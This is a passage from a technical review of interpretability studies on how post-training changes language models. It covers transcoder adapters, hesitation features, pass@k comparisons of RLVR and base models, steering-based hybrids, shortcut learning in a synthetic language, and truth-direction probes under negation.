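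The original model was usually already a chat model, and steering it along the new features often produced the same trait. For example, it denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered. For harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues conclude that the capability was already present but inactive. This doesn't follow, because steering also produced the baking belief, which researchers invented for the experiment and the original model is unlikely to have held. Steering shows only that the original model's later layers can use the direction.

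Narrow training can also leave traces that have little to do with a skill. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They averaged the difference between the tuned and original models' activations at the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding this average to the tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only question the models.

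The team attributes these traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the network can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. Removing this constant bias worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, improved them on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the bias, and ordinary chat training left little or no such trace. Studies of narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore overstate how readily post-training adds features.

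### Modelling the change in computation

A crosscoder feature describes a state, which depends on every earlier layer, so it doesn't show where training changed the computation. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, modelled the change in each feed-forward block directly. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the base model's block fixed and trained a small network T, the adapter, to supply what was missing:

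MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

Here x is the input to the block and the target is the reasoning model. The adapter computes

T(x) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec.

Each row of W_enc detects a pattern in the input. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature adds nothing unless it detects its pattern. When it does, it adds the direction in the matching column of W_dec to the state. The adapters had 8,192 features per layer, or about 229,000 in total. Hu and colleagues trained them to match the reasoning model's outputs and internal states with few active features. For training data, they used 50,000 samples of written reasoning from another model, QwQ-32B. In the version they analysed most closely, an average of 1.4 features per layer were active at each token.

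The rest of the network, including attention, came from the reasoning model, so the researchers checked whether those parts already produced the reasoning. They built a mixed model with the base model's feed-forward blocks, the reasoning model's other parts and no adapters. Its answers were about as short as the base model's and only moderately more accurate on some mathematics tests. Its most probable next token differed from the reasoning model's at 28.5% of positions, compared with 39.2% for the base model and 9% to 14% with adapters.

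With the adapters, the model wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from distillation. Fine-tuning the feed-forward blocks directly left a similar gap, so the gap probably comes mostly from the different training data.

These results show that changes outside the feed-forward blocks are not sufficient for this reasoning, but they may still be necessary. The attention heads that Park and colleagues identified could therefore contribute to it. Testing whether the changes are necessary would require the opposite mixture, with the base model's attention and the reasoning model's feed-forward blocks.

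### Mostly language and subject matter

Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of the features using examples of text that activated them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, responding to punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% related directly to the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models, for example by promoting the word "wait" or responding when the model revisits an assumption.

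The researchers suggest that reasoning training may have worked more by increasing knowledge of these subjects than by adding mechanisms for reasoning. Their evidence is a count of features, but a few reasoning features could matter more than many others. The examples also came from written reasoning, where technical content is probably common. When the same language model classified ordinary neurons, it labelled about 3% as specific to reasoning in both the base and the reasoning model.

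Hu and colleagues caution that a feature's examples show what triggers new computation, not whether the representation behind it is new. The adapter has to represent every change, including a simple increase in strength. Suppose a neuron in the base model adds a direction v with strength 1, and training raises the strength to 2. The adapter must supply the extra v, so it learns a feature that responds to the same input and adds the same direction. This feature exists only in the tuned model, even though training only strengthened an existing neuron. Many of the general-language features may have arisen this way.

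### Why the model says "wait"

The most detailed result concerns hesitation. In one example, the model with adapters had to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After it correctly reached 21 + 49 = 70, its most probable next token was "Wait". The researchers traced which adapter features contributed to that prediction.

Features that promote hesitation words contributed the most. They received input from other features that are active only at the prompt's formatting tokens, and from the text itself through the base model's computation. Neither the proposed answer, 70, nor any adapter feature for checking or uncertainty contributed meaningfully. The pattern was similar in the middle of a solution and after a typing error in the prompt. At least in these cases, "wait" did not seem to depend on the model detecting a mistake.

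The team then searched all the adapters for such features. They found 4,812 that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that respond at fixed positions in the prompt's template. Together these make up 2.4% of the features. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the average answer length from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens.

The fall in "wait" is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen most of these features because they promote hesitation words. Adding the features to the mixed model, which almost never hesitated, was a more informative test. The model used "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens with the template features alone, 1.5 times with the hesitation features alone, and 8.2 times with both groups together. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had less effect.

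Removing both groups shortened answers by more than half on four benchmarks. Accuracy didn't change on MATH500, AMC 2023 or the GPQA science questions, but on AIME 2025 it fell from 26% to 20%, or about two of the 30 problems. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. Much of the hesitation evidently wasn't needed to reach the right answer, though some of it may help on the hardest problems.

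### From new features to a module

The number of new features doesn't determine whether they form a module. In the small networks Jain and colleagues studied, as few as 5 neurons were enough for a wrapper with its own function. Gemma's 134 chat-only features respond to jokes, false statements, harmful requests and much else, so they are at most several small candidate modules. Minder and colleagues showed that adding chat-specific features makes the base model's states more like the chat model's. Testing whether a group of these features is a module would also require removing the group from the chat model.

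The hesitation features come closer, because removing them nearly eliminates hesitation and doesn't affect accuracy except on AIME. It is less clear whether the base model lacked their function. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) used a crosscoder and found features for self-correction and answer verification that were unique to distilled models. The base model had a feature for "wait", but steering with it didn't make the model correct itself more, so they concluded that it represents only the word. But Hu and colleagues cite work in which base models already reflected on their answers, and the hesitation features in Hu and colleagues' study rely mainly on the base model's representations.

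This suggests that post-training changed the model's readout more than it added a new ability, and that the template features help activate that readout in the reasoning format. Even if the combination counts as a new module, it has been shown to make the model hesitate and continue writing, not to perform logic or check answers.

There are more domain features, roughly 85,000 if the sample is representative, and they could matter more for accuracy. But it is especially doubtful that the base model lacked their function, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B already specialized in mathematics before the distillation.

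## Reasoning training: new procedures or better use of old ones

A list of features can't settle whether a base model lacked an ability or merely used it rarely. Letting the base model try each problem many times is a more direct test. If it finds the right answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1.6% in 16 attempts (pass@16) and about 64% in 1,024 (pass@1024). A base model that seems incapable after 16 attempts may therefore succeed within a thousand, and reinforcement learning could make that rare success common without adding any new ability.

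Researchers estimate pass@k for each problem by sampling n attempts, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. They then average over all problems. Training can raise this average for small k and lower it for large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

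### When the base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other developers had trained by RLVR directly from the base model. Every model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Coding and visual problems gave similar results, although most of the starting models for those tests had already been through some post-training.

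The team also trained Qwen2.5 7B itself on 2,000 competition problems and measured it along the way. These are percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

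Between steps 150 and 450, the share of new problems the model solved rose 3 points when it had one attempt at each, but fell more than 4 points when it had 256. Longer training added little accuracy on new problems and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

Yue and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that base models "consistently surpass" the trained ones when each model gets many attempts at a problem. In their comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model scored 96.2% at 256 attempts, and all six trained models scored higher, between 96.4% and 97.4%. How much reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve depends on the test and on how long training lasts.

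Comparing which problems each model solves is more informative than comparing average scores. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess has a 0.001 chance of being right, and 1,024 guesses per problem would include the correct answer for about 64% of the problems. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems that they could judge.

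Their standard for validity seems fairly lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two errors that cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is right, so the base model evidently had the idea, but it reached the answer partly by luck.

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text on average per token:

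perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token)),

where T is the number of tokens. On two AIME problems, the base model found the trained model's answers about as probable as the more probable of its own. But an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes a thousand times less probable, perplexity rises by only 0.7%, although the base model will now write that answer a thousand times less often.

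By contrast, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model, whether the models had few or many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that a student model can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, whereas a model trained by RLVR depends on what it can already produce.

### Longer training, and a count of gains and losses

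NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) is the best-known argument on the other side. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the starting model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a later NVIDIA report, describes a prolonged training run that used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty for drifting from a reference model kept the answers varied but eventually blocked further change, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

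Single-attempt gains can't settle the dispute, since Yue and colleagues also found large ones. The NVIDIA team also started from a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so any new abilities were new relative to that distilled model rather than a pretrained one.

The design suggests a way for reinforcement learning to reach new problems. NVIDIA's rewards for code and puzzles gave partial credit, such as for the share of tests a program passed. This lets a model improve on a problem before ever solving it, which the all-or-nothing reward in Yue's experiments didn't allow. The penalty for drifting from a reference model may matter as well. Yue's team found that a penalty with a fixed reference lowered pass@128 considerably, while NVIDIA used a penalty one-tenth as strong and repeatedly updated the reference.

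Later work separately counts the problems that models gain and lose the ability to solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that RLVR models lost correct solutions to more questions than they gained. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a fair number of initially unsolved problems became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Training only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. The unsolved problems aren't necessarily beyond the base model, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight attempts 92% of the time.

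The disagreement continues. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to protect problems that the base model solves only occasionally, but argues that solving problems the base model can't solve requires something more, such as distillation, search or a curriculum (a planned sequence of problems). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can go beyond the base model.

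A model can make real gains on some problems even if its overall pass@k falls at large k, so a net loss there doesn't show that RLVR builds nothing. Pass@k also doesn't show what happens inside the network. A model could become more reliable by forming a new component, or solve a new problem using components it already had.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They examined the internal states of one pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and the version of it that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

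The distilled model wrote 300 solutions, and another language model marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the *base* model on the same texts and computed a direction at layer 10:

v = average state shortly before backtracking − average state overall.

The most effective states came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. When the researchers added v to the distilled model's states, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the distilled model's own states worked about equally well, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction produced backtracking in the base model.

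The base model therefore already represented a direction that the distilled model uses to determine when to backtrack. Post-training changed the direction's effect, either by altering how it is read out or by adding a component in a later layer that responds to it. The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it must affect those words through later layers.

It is less clear what the direction represents. It is active throughout the text and predicts backtracking poorly, so Ward and colleagues suggested that it is one of several signals behind the behaviour. Random noise also made the distilled model output "wait" more often, though the backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect. Counting such words is also an imperfect measure of backtracking, because the transcoder adapters showed that a reasoning model can produce "wait" without having detected a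 mistake.

The base model was also reading solutions that the distilled model had written, so it may have recognised a hesitant passage without being able to produce one. The experiment covered only one distilled model, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning repurposes directions in the same way.

### Borrowing the timing from a reasoning model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested the more ambitious claim that a base model can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning and that training teaches it when to take each one. They used nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

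The researchers first sorted the steps into categories. For each reasoning model, they averaged the internal states within every sentence of its answers, then trained a small sparse dictionary on these averages. The dictionaries they selected had only 5 to 15 features, so each feature had to cover a broad kind of step. A language model gave the features names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations". When they retrained one dictionary from five random starting points, 93% of the features matched between runs on average.

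They then trained one steering vector per category for the base model. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's answers and noted each position where it would have produced a different next token. They used the reasoning model's internal state to assign each of these positions to a category, then adjusted that category's vector until adding it made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to apply the vector at each position.

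The result is a hybrid that writes an answer one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, a program finds the most active category in the reasoning model's state.
3. The program adds the matching vector to the base model's state, and the base model chooses the token.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed:

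recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

Four reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. DeepSeek distilled another four from R1, and QwQ-32B was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The accuracies below are percentages on MATH500, and the last column shows average recovery across that test and two others.

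| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Recovery, MATH500 | Recovery, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ 0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 95% |
| ORZ 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 81% |
| ORZ 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 62% |
| ORZ 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 68% |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | −2% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | −3% |
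| R1-distilled 14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 19% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 20% |

The reported average recovery is about 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation, but the results for the four distilled models average 8.5%. The 11% probably includes QwQ-32B, which brings the average to 10.7%.

The three 32-billion-weight pairs give the fairest comparison because they share a base model and have similar gaps. Steering closed 60% of the gap for the ORZ model and about 15% for the other two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly trains a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation changes the steps themselves. This is consistent with the attention-head study, in which supervised fine-tuning and distillation added more heads to the circuit than reinforcement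 learning did.

An earlier version of the paper circulated in 2025, and people still repeat its title as a claim about reasoning models in general. The 2026 results support that claim only for models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The claim fails for DeepSeek's distilled models, which many interpretability studies use.

Even for reinforcement learning, the 76% average is generous. The two smallest models raise it, partly because they had less to recover. On MATH500, the hybrid closed only half of the gap for the 7-billion-weight model and 60% for the largest one. Anything those models gained beyond better timing would be in the part of the gap that stayed open.

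### How much the hybrid owes to its helpers

The hybrid runs the reasoning model alongside the base model at every position to find where their preferred tokens differ, so the base model is not reasoning alone. This information is itself valuable, because a warning at each doubtful token would help anyone solving a problem.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the steering is too sparse to convey the answers, because the ORZ hybrids steer only about 5% to 12% of tokens. But a rough calculation shows that the small number of steered tokens doesn't rule this out. In a 500-token answer with 12% of tokens steered, a choice among 15 categories at each of 60 positions could carry up to about 230 bits, while picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10. Passing on an answer this way would still be hard because the steering vectors are fixed.

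The team replaced the hybrid's components one at a time in two ORZ pairs to see which mattered. The complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions gave −8% in the smaller pair and 28% in the larger. Both the vectors and the reasoning model's decisions are therefore necessary. The checks don't show whether those decisions help only with timing or also give hints about the particular problem.

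The researchers also trained the vectors, together with the network that sets their strength, to reproduce the reasoning model's choices, rather than simply finding them in the base model. In a model whose states hold 1,536 numbers, 15 vectors come to about 23,000 trained numbers, and the first layer of the strength network adds nearly 790,000 more. These additions are tiny next to the model's 1.5 billion weights, but steering can install something the base model never had, as it did with the invented belief about baking.

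Prompting may explain part of the gain. The reasoning models were told to reason step by step, while the base and hybrid models received only a bare question-and-answer prompt. The bare prompt was meant to ensure that any reasoning in the hybrid came from the vectors, so some of the gap may be accuracy that the base model would have shown with worked examples or a better instruction.

The low figures for distillation also have weaknesses. Venhoff and colleagues limited the answers used for training the vectors to 2,048 tokens. Distilled models often write far longer answers, so their vectors may mainly reflect how each answer begins. In the 14-billion-weight pair, 82% of the steering on MATH500 went to restating the problem and another 17% to the category "Metacognitive Markers". Such vectors may make a base model imitate R1's style without giving it R1's ability to calculate. The team acknowledges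 that the low recovery could reflect the limits of their method as well as new steps in the distilled models.

A program trained to choose the categories from the base model's states alone could replace the reasoning model in the hybrid. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the reasoning model, the base model must also contain most of the information about timing. If it rose much less, the reasoning model was supplying something the base model lacks. The transplant of latent policy states does not distinguish between these possibilities either.

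### Shortcuts made from single steps

Nobody can be certain what an ordinary language model's pretraining data included. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by building an artificial language and pretraining a 12-layer transformer on it from scratch.

The language has 20 symbols, and a symbol can expand into certain strings. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. Contraction reverses this. Every string on the right-hand side of a rule is unique, so a program can check any step that the model writes. Pretraining consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions. Afterwards, the model had to reduce a long string to one target symbol, as in

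ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

A correct solution can also use two kinds of shortcut that were absent from pretraining. A *parallel* step does two independent contractions at once, such as ndiq → qs. A *macro* step combines contractions that depend on each other into one, such as nds → a, where nd must first become q.

The model could write at most 256 tokens, enough for a solution made of single steps at difficulty 1. Each further level needs one more step than fits, so the model has to find shortcuts. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, rewarding outputs that had the right format and ended in the target symbol, without checking whether the steps in between were valid.

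To see what the pretrained model could already do, they gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, 16 per level:

| Attempts | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

The model made more than 16,000 attempts at level 5 and none succeeded, so its average success rate there was very probably below 1 in 5,000. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, even though it had not trained on those levels.

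The written steps show how the model did this. Early in training, it got better at single contractions. Macro steps began to increase after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single contractions by about update 12,500. Parallel steps became common later. By the end, the model had already used most of its macro steps at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing shortcuts it had learned rather than finding new ones by chance each time.

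### Why failures help

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples answers to the same problems and then learns to reproduce the successful ones. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It also produced many steps that skipped ahead, most of which broke the rules of the language.

A short derivation explains the difference. Suppose the model writes G answers to one problem and n of them succeed. A certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, reinforcement learning changes the frequency of that step in proportion to

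√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

An invalid step might appear in one of two right answers and in both of two wrong ones. Its frequency in right answers minus its frequency in wrong answers is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so reinforcement learning makes the step rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers, but half of the remaining ones contain the step, so the model learns to copy it.

Pretraining also mattered. The researchers varied how often contractions followed one another in the pretraining data. With few such chains, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macro or parallel steps. A control model trained on more contractions in total, most of them scattered between expansions, did no better. The model needed experience of applying several contractions in a row as well as knowledge of the rules.

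### The same test in Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. They then applied reinforcement learning with a limit of 128 tokens.

At the four levels where single steps didn't fit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The fine-tuned model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The researchers checked all the steps in each solution, and every solution at these levels used at least one valid macro step.

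They also tested how far the shortcuts generalised. In the table, ⊕ means that exactly one of two inputs is true, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Shortcut | Required during reinforcement learning | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

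Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model can't have memorised fixed strings. It also applied the idea to a related case that training never required, where part of the expression again has a constant value.

Qwen3-4B's training data certainly included logic, and the model may have recognised familiar operations despite the unfamiliar tokens. But it failed on the last shortcut, the absorption law, which is a standard textbook rule. This suggests that it wasn't simply recalling general knowledge. The artificial language is still the stronger evidence that the shortcuts were new.

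### New procedures from old parts

These experiments point to a third answer, in which reinforcement learning composes new procedures from parts that pretraining supplied. The single contractions came from pretraining, but the combined steps were absent from the pretraining data, and the pretrained model almost never produced the complete solutions that needed them. This could technically be called mere reweighting, but so could learning to write anything else, because a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability.

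The token limit narrows the claim. The pretrained model failed on the hardest levels partly because its slower method didn't fit within the limit, and the researchers didn't test whether it could have finished with more tokens. Training demonstrably added a faster method, which is a smaller achievement than solving a kind of problem that the model couldn't handle at any length.

This also helps reconcile the results with those of Yue and colleagues, who allowed 16,384 tokens, often enough for a base model to finish a long solution. A trained model that had learned good shortcuts would then look more efficient without solving additional problems.

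Abdulsalam and colleagues classified what the model wrote and didn't examine its internal components, so their results don't show whether a new procedure uses a new module. Three possible mechanisms for the step nds → a would produce the same text. The model could use existing components twice, with one layer turning nd into q and a later layer turning qs into a before the model writes anything. It could also use a newly stored association between nds and a, or a separate group of neurons that handles shortcuts.

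The artificial language would be a good setting for testing this, because the network is small and its pretraining is fully known. Researchers could look for components whose removal from the post-trained model prevents macro steps but leaves single contractions intact, then search the pretrained model for equivalents.

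## Truthfulness: what a model represents and what it says

When a model calls a false statement true, it may lack an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones, or it may have a signal that its answer doesn't reflect. Post-training would have to add a signal to fix the first problem, but it could fix the second by changing how the model uses the signal it already has. Truth is a convenient subject for distinguishing these cases because researchers can score a probe of the model's internal activations and the model's own answers against the same labels.

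### One truth direction for two models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the finished Instruct models and with versions whose only post-training was SFT. The models were tested on short statements about subjects such as cities, inventors, animals and chemical elements.

They first looked for where the models store such facts. They paired a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied internal states, one at a time, from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying had an effect at the city's name, the country's name and the last token. The pattern of these effects was almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about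 0.98 or more in the Llama family.

Some of this agreement follows from the design. The two statements differ only in the city, so copying the city's state in an early layer effectively changes the question, and copying the last token's state in a late layer effectively copies the answer. Only the layers in between are informative. The team also set the lower half of the scale to zero before computing correlations. Even so, single points on the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result rules out a wholesale relocation of facts, but not smaller changes.

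Du and colleagues also copied states between checkpoints. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that the old representations of facts still work and that post-training also developed new ones. But the failures could also have occurred because training changed the scale of the states or rotated them slightly. In the entity-tracking study, states from the fine-tuned models worked in the base model.

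To find a truth direction, the team subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. They computed it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. When they used the base model's direction to classify statements in Llama Instruct, accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher than with Instruct's own direction.

They then steered with the direction. For false statements, they measured

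effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before),

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If steering raises D from −0.8 to 0.6, the effect is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. In the post-trained Llama models, the base model's direction was as effective as their own to within 0.04 on every set. The direction for refusal, by contrast, changed with post-training.

For simple statements, then, post-training did not create the truth direction, and the later layers of the post-trained model still respond to the base model's version of it. These results don't show how well either model's unaided answers follow the direction. The six sets also contained no negated statements, and negation matters a great deal.

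### Bias and inverted evidence

Laubrock compared probes with answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. He asked whether a statement was true and computed an answer score from the probabilities of the next word,

s = log P("True") − log P("False"),

averaged over both orders of the two options. Base and post-trained models received the same plain prompt.

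Counting right answers would mix up two faults, since a model may prefer the word "False" whatever it reads, or it may be unable to tell the statements apart. Laubrock therefore used a measure from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study judgements:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, and z converts it into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A random ordering gives an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0, while an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest d′ that can be estimated is 4.54.

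Suppose a model gives every true statement a score of −3 and every false one −5. Both scores are negative, so it always answers "False" and is right only half the time. Its d′ is still at the maximum, because adding 4 to every score would make all its answers correct. If the scores were swapped, adding a constant wouldn't correct them. A negative d′ therefore means that whatever distinguishes true statements pushes the model towards "False". A general preference for one answer can't produce this, because it shifts all the scores equally.

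### Answers that ignore "not"

The negated statements were of the form "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock trained a probe on each model's states at the last position of the prompt and compared it with the model's answers. All values are d′:

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
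| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Four base models answered far worse than their probes, and post-training closed most or all of the gap; the other two had no gap to close. The Gemma figures are less reliable, because those base models put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False". When the statement came before the question, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus did even worse, at −0.14 and −2.13, and SFT again fixed this.

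Laubrock takes the probes as evidence that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation but didn't use the result in their answers. The probes can't establish this, because every statement in the set contains "not" and is therefore true exactly when the city isn't in the named country. A probe can score perfectly by detecting that mismatch, even if the model ignored the "not".

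His own check supports this. A probe trained on plain statements and applied to negated ones scored −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in Apertus, so the base models' truth direction tracked whether city and country matched and ignored the negation. After SFT, the same test gave +0.69 and +3.05. The base models may therefore have lacked the step that reverses the judgement when a statement contains "not", or had a version too weak to matter. Training a probe on plain and negated statements together would help settle this, because the probe could no longer succeed just by checking whether city and country match.

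For affirmative statements about diverse facts, post-training changed the answers much less. In OLMo 2, the score for the answers rose from 1.79 to 1.84, and the probe scored only 2.15 in the base model. The base model was already using most of the information a probe could find, and post-training didn't add to that information. In OLMo 3, the scores for the answers and the probe both fell slightly.

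### Locating the repair

To find the weights responsible, Laubrock stitched the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other at different depths and measured d′ for each hybrid's answers.

On 300 of the pairs, OLMo 2 scored 0.63 before SFT and 3.20 after it. A hybrid with 8 base layers at the bottom and SFT layers above scored 3.76, but one with 16 base layers scored 0.38. The same hybrids of Apertus scored 4.15 and −0.94. Most of the necessary changes were therefore in layers 9 to 16 of each model's 32 layers.

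In the opposite arrangement, placing the first 12 SFT layers of Apertus under 20 base layers produced the complete repair. The upper base layers could evidently turn the corrected states into correct answers without SFT, so SFT changed more than the last stage, which turns states into words.

Patching between the checkpoints then showed where in the prompt the difference lay. Laubrock copied the post-trained model's states into the base model, at one layer and a chosen set of positions at a time, and computed the share of the repair that they transferred:

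share = (d′ patched − d′ base) / (d′ post-trained − d′ base).

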